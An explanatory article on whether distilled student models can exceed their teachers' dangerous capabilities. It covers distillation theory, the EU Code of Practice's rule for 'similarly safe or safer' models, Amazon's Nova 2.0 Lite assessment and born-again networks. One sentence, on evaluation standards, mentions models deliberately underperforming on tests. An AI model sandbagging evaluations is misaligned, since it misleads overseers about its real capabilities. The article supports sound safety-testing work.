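# Whether a distilled student's dangerous capabilities are bounded by its teacher's

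## Why a distilled student might be expected to stay below its teacher

Companies that build large AI models usually release them in families. The largest or most capable model is the flagship, and its smaller siblings are faster and cost less to run. Before a release, the leading developers test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, chiefly in cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, and automated AI research. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of these abilities at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Full testing is slow and expensive, so a developer that has finished testing its flagship has to decide how much of the testing to repeat before releasing a smaller sibling.

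A developer can run fewer tests on a flagship model's smaller sibling and rely on the flagship's results for the rest. Google took this approach when it stated that it could rely on Gemini 3 Pro's results for Gemini 3 Flash. The case for reduced testing rests on distillation, which developers often use to make small models. They train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, and it seems natural that a copy should not exceed its original. If a student does exceed its teacher in a dangerous domain, it could reach the public with safeguards fit for a weaker model.

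### How distillation works

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and usual form. A neural network outputs a probability for every possible answer, and even the tiny probabilities carry information. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. Ordinary training doesn't use these comparisons, because the picture's label is just "BMW". Distillation trains a small network to match all of a large network's probabilities. On a test of handwritten digits, the paper's large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

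In a language model the possible answers are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token at each position in a text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the basic loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as an average over all these positions:

loss = average over contexts x of KL( T(· | x) ‖ S(· | x) )

Here T(y | x) and S(y | x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token y after the context x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's list of probabilities lies from the teacher's:

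KL( T ‖ S ) = sum over y of T(y | x) · log( T(y | x) / S(y | x) )

The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise, so the lowest possible loss belongs to an exact copy.

This formula doesn't include the right answer. In an invented example with two possible answers, the teacher gives a probability of 0.4 to the right one and 0.6 to the wrong one. A student that copies those probabilities has a loss of zero. A student that gives 0.9 to the right answer has a loss of 0.75 (with natural logarithms), while one that gives 0.9 to the wrong answer has a loss of 0.31, so training on this loss would push harder against the student that favors the right answer.

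### The argument for a bound

Distillation trains a student to match its teacher, and a student that did so perfectly would have exactly the teacher's ability. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) state in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that such a student could not outperform its teacher.

A student is also unlikely to match its teacher because it usually has far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and cannot represent everything that the teacher does. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on many teacher–student pairs of language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher got better, and beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled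 for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of networks that classify sprays of particles in physics experiments, a student with one thousand parameters ended up as far from its teacher with distillation as without it.

A student that gets all its information from its teacher also picks up the teacher's errors. The jet-tagging study found this in a group of cases where a student without a teacher did better than the teacher. In those cases, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes, although overall it removed many more mistakes than it added.

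A student trained only to imitate its teacher, and too small to do so perfectly, should perform worse than the teacher. In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results, the student's loss on real text equals the teacher's loss plus a term that shrinks as the student grows and trains on more data. That term is always positive, so the formula implies that a student can approach its teacher but never pass it. The formula predicts the measured losses to within about 1%. Some students did beat their teachers, but they were larger than their teachers and had limited distillation data, and with more data their loss rose back to the teacher's level. Commercial students are normally smaller than their teachers. These results are fairly good evidence that the bound holds for training by pure imitation, as judged by average skill at predicting text.

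### Premises that can fail

Both qualifications matter. The first is that imitation loss does not measure task success. Suppose that the teacher from the earlier example, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, and its student each output their more probable answer. The teacher gets the question wrong. A student that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 gets it right, although its loss of about 0.02 makes it a very close copy. Imitation errors are just as capable of making the student wrong where the teacher is right, so this alone does not give students an advantage. But a low loss cannot guarantee that a student scores lower than its teacher.

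A teacher can also give a low score to a whole action that is useful. *RetireOPD* (2026) describes a student working through simulated household tasks while a teacher model scores each step. In one successful run, the student correctly headed for the microwave, but the teacher scored that move strongly negative. Further imitation would have trained the student out of it. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied a wider set of models and found no statistically significant correlation in mathematics between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher. The strongest teachers also did not produce the strongest students.

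Distilled students rarely copy their teachers exactly. Given enough data, Stanton and colleagues got a small digit classifier to agree with a teacher of the same architecture on more than 99% of test images. Agreement was far lower with a larger image network. That student also shared its teacher's architecture, so it could in principle have matched the teacher, but training failed to find the matching solution.

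The argument also assumes that the student learns from the teacher alone, and developers have good reason not to train it that way. Hinton and colleagues already advised adding a small term for the true labels. A small model typically cannot match its targets exactly, they wrote, and it helps if it errs towards the correct answer. Lu and Liu use a mixture of the same kind:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss on the real text) + α · (loss against the teacher)

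The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher gets. In the experiments, pure imitation (α = 1) generally did worse than a mixture. In one pair, a teacher of 0.7 billion parameters averaged 37.8% on fifteen benchmarks, while a student of 1.7 billion parameters averaged 40.1% without a teacher. Adding the weaker teacher with a low α still raised the student's accuracy by a relative 1.3%. The student outscored its teacher even without distillation, so not all of its ability came from the teacher.

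Rewards are another source of improvement from outside the teacher. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, such as a program that passes its tests, so no teacher's answer sets the target. The gains on top of distillation can be modest. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), learning from strong teachers raised a small model's score on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then added 1.8 points. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) reports that, on one set of competition problems, imitating the combined solutions of several frontier models lowered a coding student's score from 5.9% to 2.9%, while reinforcement learning on the same material raised it to a peak of 8.8%. With scores this low, the difference may come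 down to a few problems, so this result alone is weak evidence. Neither paper shows a student overtaking its teachers, but both show a student improving through reinforcement learning, either after imitation or without it, and a reward for working code doesn't limit that improvement to the teacher's level.

Training can also stop early, and that can make a student more accurate than the model it copies. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, work this out for linear regression, a simple model in which the mathematics is exact. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. After training for a time t it has learned a pattern of strength λ to the fraction 1 − e^(−λt). The student learns from the teacher's outputs and not from the original data, so its fraction is the teacher's multiplied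 by its own:

(1 − e^(−λt)) · (1 − e^(−λT))

where T is the teacher's training time. Put in some numbers, with equal training times. For a strong pattern with λt = 5, the teacher has learned 99.3% and the student 98.7%. For a weak one with λt = 0.5, the figures are 39% and 15%. The student keeps almost all of the strong pattern and drops more than half of what the teacher had of the weak one. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, such as wrong labels, the student comes out ahead. Nagarajan and colleagues saw this with image data that they had partly mislabelled on purpose, where a student did 3% better than an identical teacher. If the weak patterns are real but rare knowledge, the same filtering does harm, and they found that distillation can indeed hurt when the teacher has not fitted its own training data well.

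No settled theory predicts which of these effects will be stronger in a given case. In their survey of the field, *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*, Wang and Yoon (2020) found no common account of how knowledge passes from teacher to student, and Busbridge and colleagues still noted a lack of consensus five years later. A developer therefore cannot derive the bound for its own models and has to measure it.

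### Average, domain and threshold

"The student cannot exceed the teacher" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on them differently. The average claim is that the student scores lower than the teacher overall. The domain claim is that the student scores no higher in any domain, such as cyber or biology. The threshold claim is that if the teacher is below a capability threshold, so is the student.

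Reduced testing needs only the threshold claim. A student may well beat its teacher in some dangerous domain without upsetting a safety decision, provided that its lead is smaller than the teacher's margin, the distance between the teacher's measured capability and the threshold above it. The average claim, which is the one that most distillation research addresses, gives a developer very little, because thresholds apply domain by domain. Some invented scores make the difference plain:

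| | Cyber | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60 | 60 | none |
| Teacher | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Student | 62 | 40 | 51 |

The student averages 51 to the teacher's 54 and is much weaker in biology. But in cyber it scores 12 points above the teacher, which was 10 points below the threshold, so the student crosses it. A developer that had tested only the teacher would have released this student without the safeguards its own framework requires. If the student had scored 57 in cyber, the domain claim would still have been false, but reduced testing would have done no harm because the student would have stayed below the threshold. In biology the teacher is only 2 points below the threshold, so a student that led it by 3 would have crossed.

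In *Following the Teacher's Footsteps*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) divide a task into the region where the student makes smaller errors than the teacher and the region where it makes larger ones. The overall gap between the two models is the sum of the gaps in the two regions, so the student wins overall when its lead in one outweighs its deficit in the other. A student can also lose overall and still lead in one region. Feng and colleagues describe the division as ubiquitous. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), for example, a student of 4 billion parameters beat its 30-billion-parameter teacher on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME25 and AMC23.

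A student's strong region may not be a dangerous one. The most likely exception is probably a small model that its developer has tuned heavily for programming, since that skill should carry over to hacking far better than to biology. There is also some reason to doubt that a developer can keep a student weak in a subject by leaving it out of the distillation data. In a toy problem, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits on which they trained a student. After they adjusted one number in its output layer, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

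### Students and siblings

Testing any of these claims directly requires knowing which model taught which, and developers rarely publish that. Busbridge and colleagues list Gemma and Gemini, Minitron and AFM as families in which distillation during the first stage of training gave better models than ordinary training. The list shows that distillation was used somewhere in each family, but it doesn't identify the teacher of any particular small model, and that teacher may be a version the developer never released.

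The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an exception. It names OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher of Microsoft's small model phi-4 and reports that phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The domain claim is therefore false for these two models. Scores on general science and mathematics cannot settle whether the threshold claim is also false.

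Because of this secrecy, the bound can be tested on known students in research experiments, where the teacher is known, but in commercial families only on siblings, which may or may not be students of the flagship. A sibling that beats its flagship is therefore poor evidence about distillation itself. This hardly matters for safety, because a developer that skips tests on a sibling is relying on the flagship's results whether or not the sibling was distilled from it, and a sibling over a threshold is equally dangerous either way.

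### Ability and willingness

Two models' test scores can also differ because a score depends on what a model is willing to do as well as what it is able to do. The "Phi-4 Technical Report" gives a harmless example. Before its final training, phi-4 scored higher than a rival model of similar size on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its developers then deliberately changed its behaviour to benefit users rather than to raise the score, and the finished model scored below the rival. That drop should not be read as lost knowledge.

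In tests of dangerous capability, unwilling models usually refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flagship and its sibling could each solve 60 out of 100 hacking exercises, but the flagship refuses 20 of those 60 while the sibling refuses none. They score 40 and 60, so the sibling seems far ahead even though it is no more able. If the threshold is 50, the flagship also seems to be 10 points below it when its real ability is above it. This second error is worse, because reduced testing would apply the false margin to every sibling. A comparison of two models is informative about their abilities only if the testers have removed refusals from both, or at least counted them.

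## Rules that allow less testing of smaller models

A developer that wants to rely on one model's test results when it releases another needs a standard for deciding whether the two are similar enough, and the European Union has written one. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet them. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, some of those duties do not apply to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

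The Code is voluntary, but *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) says it will probably be the practical route for most developers, because those that show compliance in other ways may face closer scrutiny. A developer that breaches the Act itself can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

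### Conditions for lighter treatment

A developer that signs the Code normally fully assesses each model before release. It identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation.

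The lighter treatment depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, has received the report. It can also serve if it was already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025. In both cases, the developer must know the model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The allowance for older models is a weak point because some of them may never have been assessed as thoroughly as the Code requires.

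The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
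3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

A smaller or different architecture therefore does not by itself disqualify a model. The third condition mentions safeguards because a "safe" reference model may still be capable, with risks that are acceptable only because of filters and monitoring. An equally capable model without them would fail the condition.

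None of the conditions mentions distillation. Training on the reference model's outputs doesn't count toward qualifying, and a model unrelated to the reference can also qualify. The reference can come from another company if the developer has all the information a full assessment would need, including the reference model's parameters. Leaving out distillation is sensible because a shared lineage guarantees little.

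### What the developer saves

The rule mostly removes outside checks:

| Duty | Normal requirement | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Qualified independent evaluators test the model for each risk | Waived |
| Outside access after release | Evaluators get free access to the most capable version and to one with the fewest safeguards | Waived |
| Updates to the AI Office | A new report at least every six months for the developer's most capable models | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
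| Public summary of the model report | The developer publishes one where assessing or reducing risks requires it | Waived |
| Public summary of the safety framework | The developer publishes one where assessing or reducing risks requires it | Waived if all the developer's models qualify |

The developer must still send the AI Office a report on the new model, justifying how both models meet their criteria. But if the developer publishes no summary, outsiders may be unable to check the comparison.

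It is less clear how far the rule reduces the developer's own testing. The Code does not explicitly exempt developers from in-house evaluations, but it refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the full assessment, and its preamble says that signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. A developer could read those passages as permission to run fewer tests itself. Google relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results for Gemini 3 Flash in its own tests under its own framework, which is different from dropping an outside evaluation.

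The lighter treatment can also end. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it skipped. Without this rule, an error in the reference model's assessment would carry over to every model that relied on it.

### From derived models to similar models

Earlier drafts put more weight on where a model came from. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included only a general principle in its preamble, that comprehensive measures were less necessary where there was "good reason to believe" that a new model would show the same capabilities and tendencies as models already in safe use. It prescribed no test for checking this belief.

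The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told developers to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risks. It also required outside assessment before release unless a model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, based its template for company policies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, largely on that draft. The template shows how a developer might have applied the draft to a model made through "minor modifications" to one the developer had already assessed. If the reasons for accepting the original model's risk "clearly apply" to the new one, the developer may omit some or all of the assessment. Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, welcomed its treatment of derived models as a way to avoid duplicated effort.

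A distilled student doesn't fit that wording well, because training a new, smaller network is hardly a minor modification of the old one, even if the new network imitates it closely. The final Code replaces the originator with a reference model and calls for scores. A developer can no longer rely on a model's origin alone, but a student can now qualify without being a minor modification of its teacher.

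### The rule and the three claims

The rule compares models one risk at a time, since a model counts as similarly safe or safer only "with regard to a systemic risk". It doesn't use the average claim, which is about overall scores. In the earlier invented example, the student crossed the threshold in cyber but was far behind its teacher in biology. It could qualify for lighter treatment in biology but not in cyber, which is right in both cases.

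In the harmless variant of that example, the student scored 57 in cyber, 7 points above the teacher. That lead is probably too large to count as minor, so the Code would require an outside evaluation even though the student is below the threshold. This is stricter than necessary for safety, because the Code requires something close to the domain claim when the threshold claim would be enough.

The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in the comparison to cover uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model. The margin doesn't measure how far the reference model is below a threshold. That distance matters only for the allowance for minor gains, since the same small gain adds more risk close to a threshold. The Code puts no number on "minor", "negligible" or "sufficiently wide", so the developer, which has a commercial interest in the answer,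 first decides whether a model meets these terms.

A light-weight benchmark can miss an advantage that appears only when a model works for hours with good tools. The Code partly guards against this by applying its general evaluation standards, which call for steps to prevent a model from deliberately underperforming and for elicitation (the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out a model's full ability) at least as good as a likely attacker could manage. If developers follow these standards, the scores should reflect what the models can do. But the more work a developer puts into elicitation, the less light-weight the test becomes.

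A separate, looser exemption in the Code removes the commitment to protect a model's parameters against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The wording does not specify a domain, so it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a small model that is inferior overall but better at hacking.

### The case for testing less

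Developers have good reasons to want such rules. For most risks and methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing an evaluation. It expects testers to have qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field. At 20 days for each combination of model and risk, one team testing a family of five models in turn for the four risks on the Code's list would need 400 business days, against 80 for the flagship alone. Teams can work in parallel, but the number of experts in virology or cyberattack is limited. The preamble to the European Commission's second draft acknowledges that many risk assessment methods bring "significant workload and costs", and encourages developers to share evaluations and infrastructure.

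The number of models is growing too. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Soder and Prović put the number of models above that threshold at about 33 in July 2025. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers.

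There is also a safety argument for concentrating on the strongest model. Weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is, so a developer that spreads its testers over five models may underestimate the danger of all five. Focusing on the flagship gives a better estimate of the most the family can do. The Code takes a similar approach after release, giving outside evaluators access to the most capable version on the market for each risk.

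This argument works only if the developer knows which model is strongest in each domain, and that may not always be the flagship. Under METR's template, a developer starts with automated screening, moves to more intensive evaluations where the screening raises concerns, and gives priority to risks where the model is closest to a limit. Applied to a family, that would mean screening every sibling in every dangerous domain, then running the intensive evaluations only on the strongest model in each. The developer would still avoid most of the intensive testing, without assuming that the largest model is always the strongest.

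### Nova 2.0 Lite: a small model with its own assessment

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is stricter and requires a risk assessment in each dangerous domain for every release. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon applied it to Nova 2.0 Lite. The paper does not name a teacher, and it compares the model with two higher-tier models from the previous generation, Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova Premier.

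The framework sets one critical threshold in each of three domains. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if its expert-level guidance would go beyond what public tools allow and let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. It crosses the cyber threshold if it would let a non-expert find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond the reach of existing public tools. The threshold for automated AI research is far higher, because the model would have to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

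Amazon began with automated benchmarks, for which Krishna and colleagues give these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem (hazardous chemistry knowledge) | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in lab procedures) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-bench (longer answers on lab protocols) | 11 | 23 | 24 |
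| Virology Capabilities Test | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench, without guidance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, with guidance | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

In biology, Lite and Premier are almost level, and both score above the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged on the virology test. Lite leads in chemistry and, by a wider ratio, on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Amazon used 40 of these exercises, so without guidance Lite solved four and Premier one. The sample is small and the gains were mostly on easy challenges, but a developer that wanted to use Premier as a reference model under the EU rule would still find it hard to call a fourfold score a minor gain.

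The more resource-intensive tests still found Lite below the critical threshold. Security experts tried it on Hack The Box, a set of realistic practice networks, first on its own, then with extra context, and finally as an assistant to a human tester. It gave a marginal improvement in cloud security and no material help in finding new high-value vulnerabilities. On the AI research tasks, it wrote competent code but made basic mistakes. In one, it copied weights between two models whose dimensions did not match, and in another it designed a network but overlooked the need to train it. METR reviewed transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied and agreed that the model was below the research threshold. In cyber, Lite beat an older, higher-tier model, so the domain claim fails for this pair, but the extra capability was harmless because Lite stayed below the critical threshold.

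The CBRN study gives the best reason for assessing a small model separately. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, ran it with nearly 800 participants and placed Lite below the overall threshold, but found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. The automated CBRN tests covered only biology and chemistry, so comparing their scores could not have revealed the problem. Krishna and colleagues give no corresponding result for Premier, so Lite may not have been any worse in this respect. They also credit Amazon's existing safety systems for the lower risk in the chemical, biological and nuclear domains, which suggests that the participants used a version with its safeguards on. If so, the study is weaker evidence of what the model could do without them.

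This assessment also substitutes for one of the model behind Nova Act, Amazon's service for building agents that operate software through its user interface. That model is a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna and colleagues describe their results as "also indicative" of it, but report no separate scores.

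## Born-again networks: students that beat identical teachers

A model's origin is not enough to determine what it can do, so the European rule and Amazon's framework both depend on test scores. The classic evidence comes from *Born-Again Neural Networks*, in which Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers identical in design to their teachers. Most of these students made fewer errors than their teachers.

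### The 2018 experiments

The procedure, now usually called self-distillation, has four steps:

1. Train a network on labelled images in the ordinary way until it stops improving. This is the teacher.
2. Create a second network of the same design with new random parameters, so that it starts with nothing the teacher has learned.
3. Train it on the same images, with the teacher's output probabilities as the target. Some runs add the true labels.
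4. Use this student as the teacher of a third network, and so on.

The main tests used CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and DenseNets, a family of image-recognition networks. The numbers in each name describe the network's depth and width. These are the error rates on test images, in per cent:

| Network | Teacher | Student | Student with another random start |
|---|---|---|---|
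| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.61 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.62 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.26 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.13 |

All eight students beat their teachers, by 0.9 points on average. The two students of DenseNet-112-33 differed only in their random starting parameters, yet their results differ by 0.66 points, so half of the largest gain could be due to chance. But chance could explain the whole pattern only if it had helped the students of all four teachers.

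These students learned from the teacher's outputs alone, and adding the true labels made the gains smaller. The teachers had generally reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so their outputs already contained the right answers, along with information about the wrong ones. The gains are therefore weaker evidence than they seem against the argument that a student needs some other source to surpass its teacher.

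Language models behaved differently, in that students beat their teachers only when they trained on the real text as well as the teacher's outputs. Furlanello and colleagues tested two small models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Perplexity fell from 80.05 for the teacher to 76.97 for the student in a model of 19 million parameters, and from 71.87 to 68.56 in one of 52 million. The likely reason the students needed the real text, according to the paper, is that these teachers were far from predicting their own training text perfectly, so their outputs could not replace it.

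On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, five of eight networks improved, but the three largest got slightly worse. The error of the biggest, DenseNet-80-120, rose from 3.37% to 3.54%, a difference of 17 images in 10,000. Networks this accurate have little room to improve.

### Students of a different size or design

The experiments with students that differ from their teacher are closer to commercial practice. The teacher was DenseNet-90-60, which had a 17.69% error rate. The paper gives the model's size as 16.1 million parameters in one place and 22.4 million in another.

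| Student's parameters | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| 5.1 million | 19.83 |
| 10.1 million | 17.3 |
| 13.7 million | 16.43 |
| 80.5 million | 18.89 |

The student with 10.1 million parameters beat a larger teacher, but only by 0.39 points, a lead that a different random start could produce. The student with 13.7 million parameters is better evidence, because it led by 1.26 points and was also smaller than the teacher, with twice as many layers but narrower ones. The students with 5.1 million and 80.5 million parameters both fell well behind. The capacity argument explains only the first of these results, so the student's design mattered as well as its size.

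Furlanello and colleagues also trained DenseNet-90-60 students with weaker teachers of a different design, Wide-ResNet. A teacher with 19.08% error produced a student with 16.79%, better than the 17.69% that the same DenseNet reached when trained on labels alone. A much worse teacher, with 30.05% error, produced a student with 24.93%, which was five points better than its teacher but seven points worse than the DenseNet trained without one. A student can therefore beat its teacher because of its own capacity, even when distillation has made it worse.

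### Why a copy can do better

One explanation is that the teacher's probabilities contain information about which classes are similar, as in Hinton and colleagues' BMW example. Researchers call these probabilities soft labels and the information "dark knowledge". It varies from picture to picture. In *Training Deep Neural Networks in Generations*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2018) looked at which class a network ranked second. For pictures of cars, it was a truck 60% of the time, a ship 19% and an airplane 7%.

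Soft labels also change how much each picture counts. Each training step adjusts the student's score for the right class in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. If the student gives the right class a probability of 0.3, an ordinary label, which has a target of 1, produces a difference of 0.7. A teacher that gives the class 0.95 produces a difference of 0.65, and one that gives it 0.4 produces only 0.1. Pictures with less confident teacher labels therefore have less influence on the student.

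Furlanello and colleagues designed two control experiments to separate these effects. In one, students trained on the true labels, with each picture weighted by the teacher's highest probability. This keeps the reweighting and removes everything about the wrong classes. In the other, the teacher's highest probability stayed in place and the rest were shuffled at random among the other classes, so a BMW might now look a little like a carrot. This keeps the softness of the labels but destroys the information about similarity. The table gives the resulting reductions in error compared with the teacher, in percentage points:

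| Network | Full soft labels | Shuffled soft labels | Confidence weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 1.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Shuffling the labels, which made the class similarities wrong, removed about 60% of the average gain, so dark knowledge seems to account for most of it. The shuffled labels still helped all four networks, so softness is useful in itself. The evidence for reweighting is weak. The paper reports improvements in three of the four networks, but its own figures show two improvements, a tie and a loss. All these shares are rough because results vary so much with the random start.

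Softness probably helps by regularization, which keeps a network from fitting accidents in its training data. The linear-regression result described earlier, in which a student keeps strong patterns and drops weak ones, is one form of regularization. Nagarajan and colleagues found a related effect in more than 20 experiments with images and text, where students exaggerated their teachers' confidence. In the image experiments, students were usually even less sure than their teachers on examples where the teachers were unsure. Students exaggerated confidence even when they had the same design as their teachers, so a lack of capacity cannot be the cause.

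If soft labels cause the improvement, a teacher's accuracy should matter less than how informative its outputs are. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a teacher to assign some probability to a few similar classes, which made the teacher less accurate. The best of its successors over ten generations reached 73.72% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.61% for a line that started from an ordinary teacher.

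The simplest kind of regularization, label smoothing, does not fit the evidence from language models. It spreads a little probability evenly over all the wrong answers, so it should help most with easy tokens, where models are overconfident. Lu and Liu found that distillation helped most with hard ones. With each teacher at its best setting, perplexity improved by 4–12% on the hardest tokens and by 0–1% on easy ones. They also compared the teacher's predictions with those of an undistilled model of the student's size. The student improved by 30–40% where only the teacher had the correct token among its ten likeliest, and got 55–65% worse where only the undistilled model did. Even a teacher of the same size correctly predicts some tokens that the student would have missed, and gets others wrong that the student would have got right. The real text in the training mixture limits the damage from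 the teacher's errors.

### Repeated rounds

According to Allen-Zhu and Li's "multi-view hypothesis", two similar networks learn different features. You can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, and a single network tends to learn only some of these. A student learns its teacher's features and, because it starts from different random parameters, also finds some of its own. This makes it a little like an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged.

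Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* that accuracy usually does not keep rising over successive generations. It would if this were the full explanation, because each generation would add more features. In one series on CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 95.57% for the teacher to 95.80%, 95.58% and 95.62% over three rounds. A few other series did rise steadily, but by tiny amounts. Furlanello and colleagues had also seen the gains level off, with errors of 16.62%, 16.44% and 16.72% for three generations of DenseNet-90-60. When Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure, the first student was slightly less accurate than its teacher (71.41% against 71.55%), but later students reached about 72.5%.

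Regularization explains the levelling off better. In the linear-regression model, each round multiplies the share of a pattern that remains by the same fraction. For a fairly strong pattern (λt = 2), the teacher learns 86% of it, the first student 75% and the third student 56%. Early rounds mostly remove noise, but later ones increasingly remove patterns the network needs.

Pham and colleagues prefer an explanation based on flat minima. A network has settled in a flat minimum if small changes to its parameters barely affect its loss, and such networks often do better on new data. On CIFAR-10, the first round of distillation led to a flatter minimum than the teacher's and later rounds made little difference, which matches the accuracy results. But flatness can't be the full explanation either, because the paper's appendix reports that on a set of house-number photographs, the first student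 was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) although both measures of flatness put it in a sharper minimum.

Pham and colleagues also criticise the use of born-again networks as an ensemble. Furlanello and colleagues got their lowest CIFAR-100 error, 14.9%, by averaging several generations. But when Pham and colleagues compared such an ensemble with one of independently trained networks, the independent networks did better at every setting they tried. An ensemble works because its members make different mistakes, and successive generations became increasingly alike. These results don't undermine the finding that a single student can beat its teacher, but they do make training a long series of generations a poor use of computing power.

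Some of the earlier gains also looked better than they were because the teachers were weak. Pham and colleagues trained a small network carefully and reached 76.30% accuracy on CIFAR-100 before any distillation, while a larger network in Allen-Zhu and Li's study reached only 73.14% after it. Distillation still raised the small network's accuracy to 77.73%, so the effect is real, but careful training made a larger difference.

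### Language models trained on their own outputs

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) contains the closest recent counterpart to the 2018 procedure. A teacher of 300 million parameters, trained on about 200 million tokens of real text, generated new text without any prompt. A fresh network of the same design then trained on equal amounts of real and generated text. The student reached a loss of 3.44, compared with the teacher's 3.71 (a perplexity of about 31, down from 41). A student trained only on generated text did much worse than the teacher, with a loss of 4.07. This is expected from information theory, since processing the teacher's knowledge cannot add to it. The first student was able to beat the teacher because it also trained on real text.

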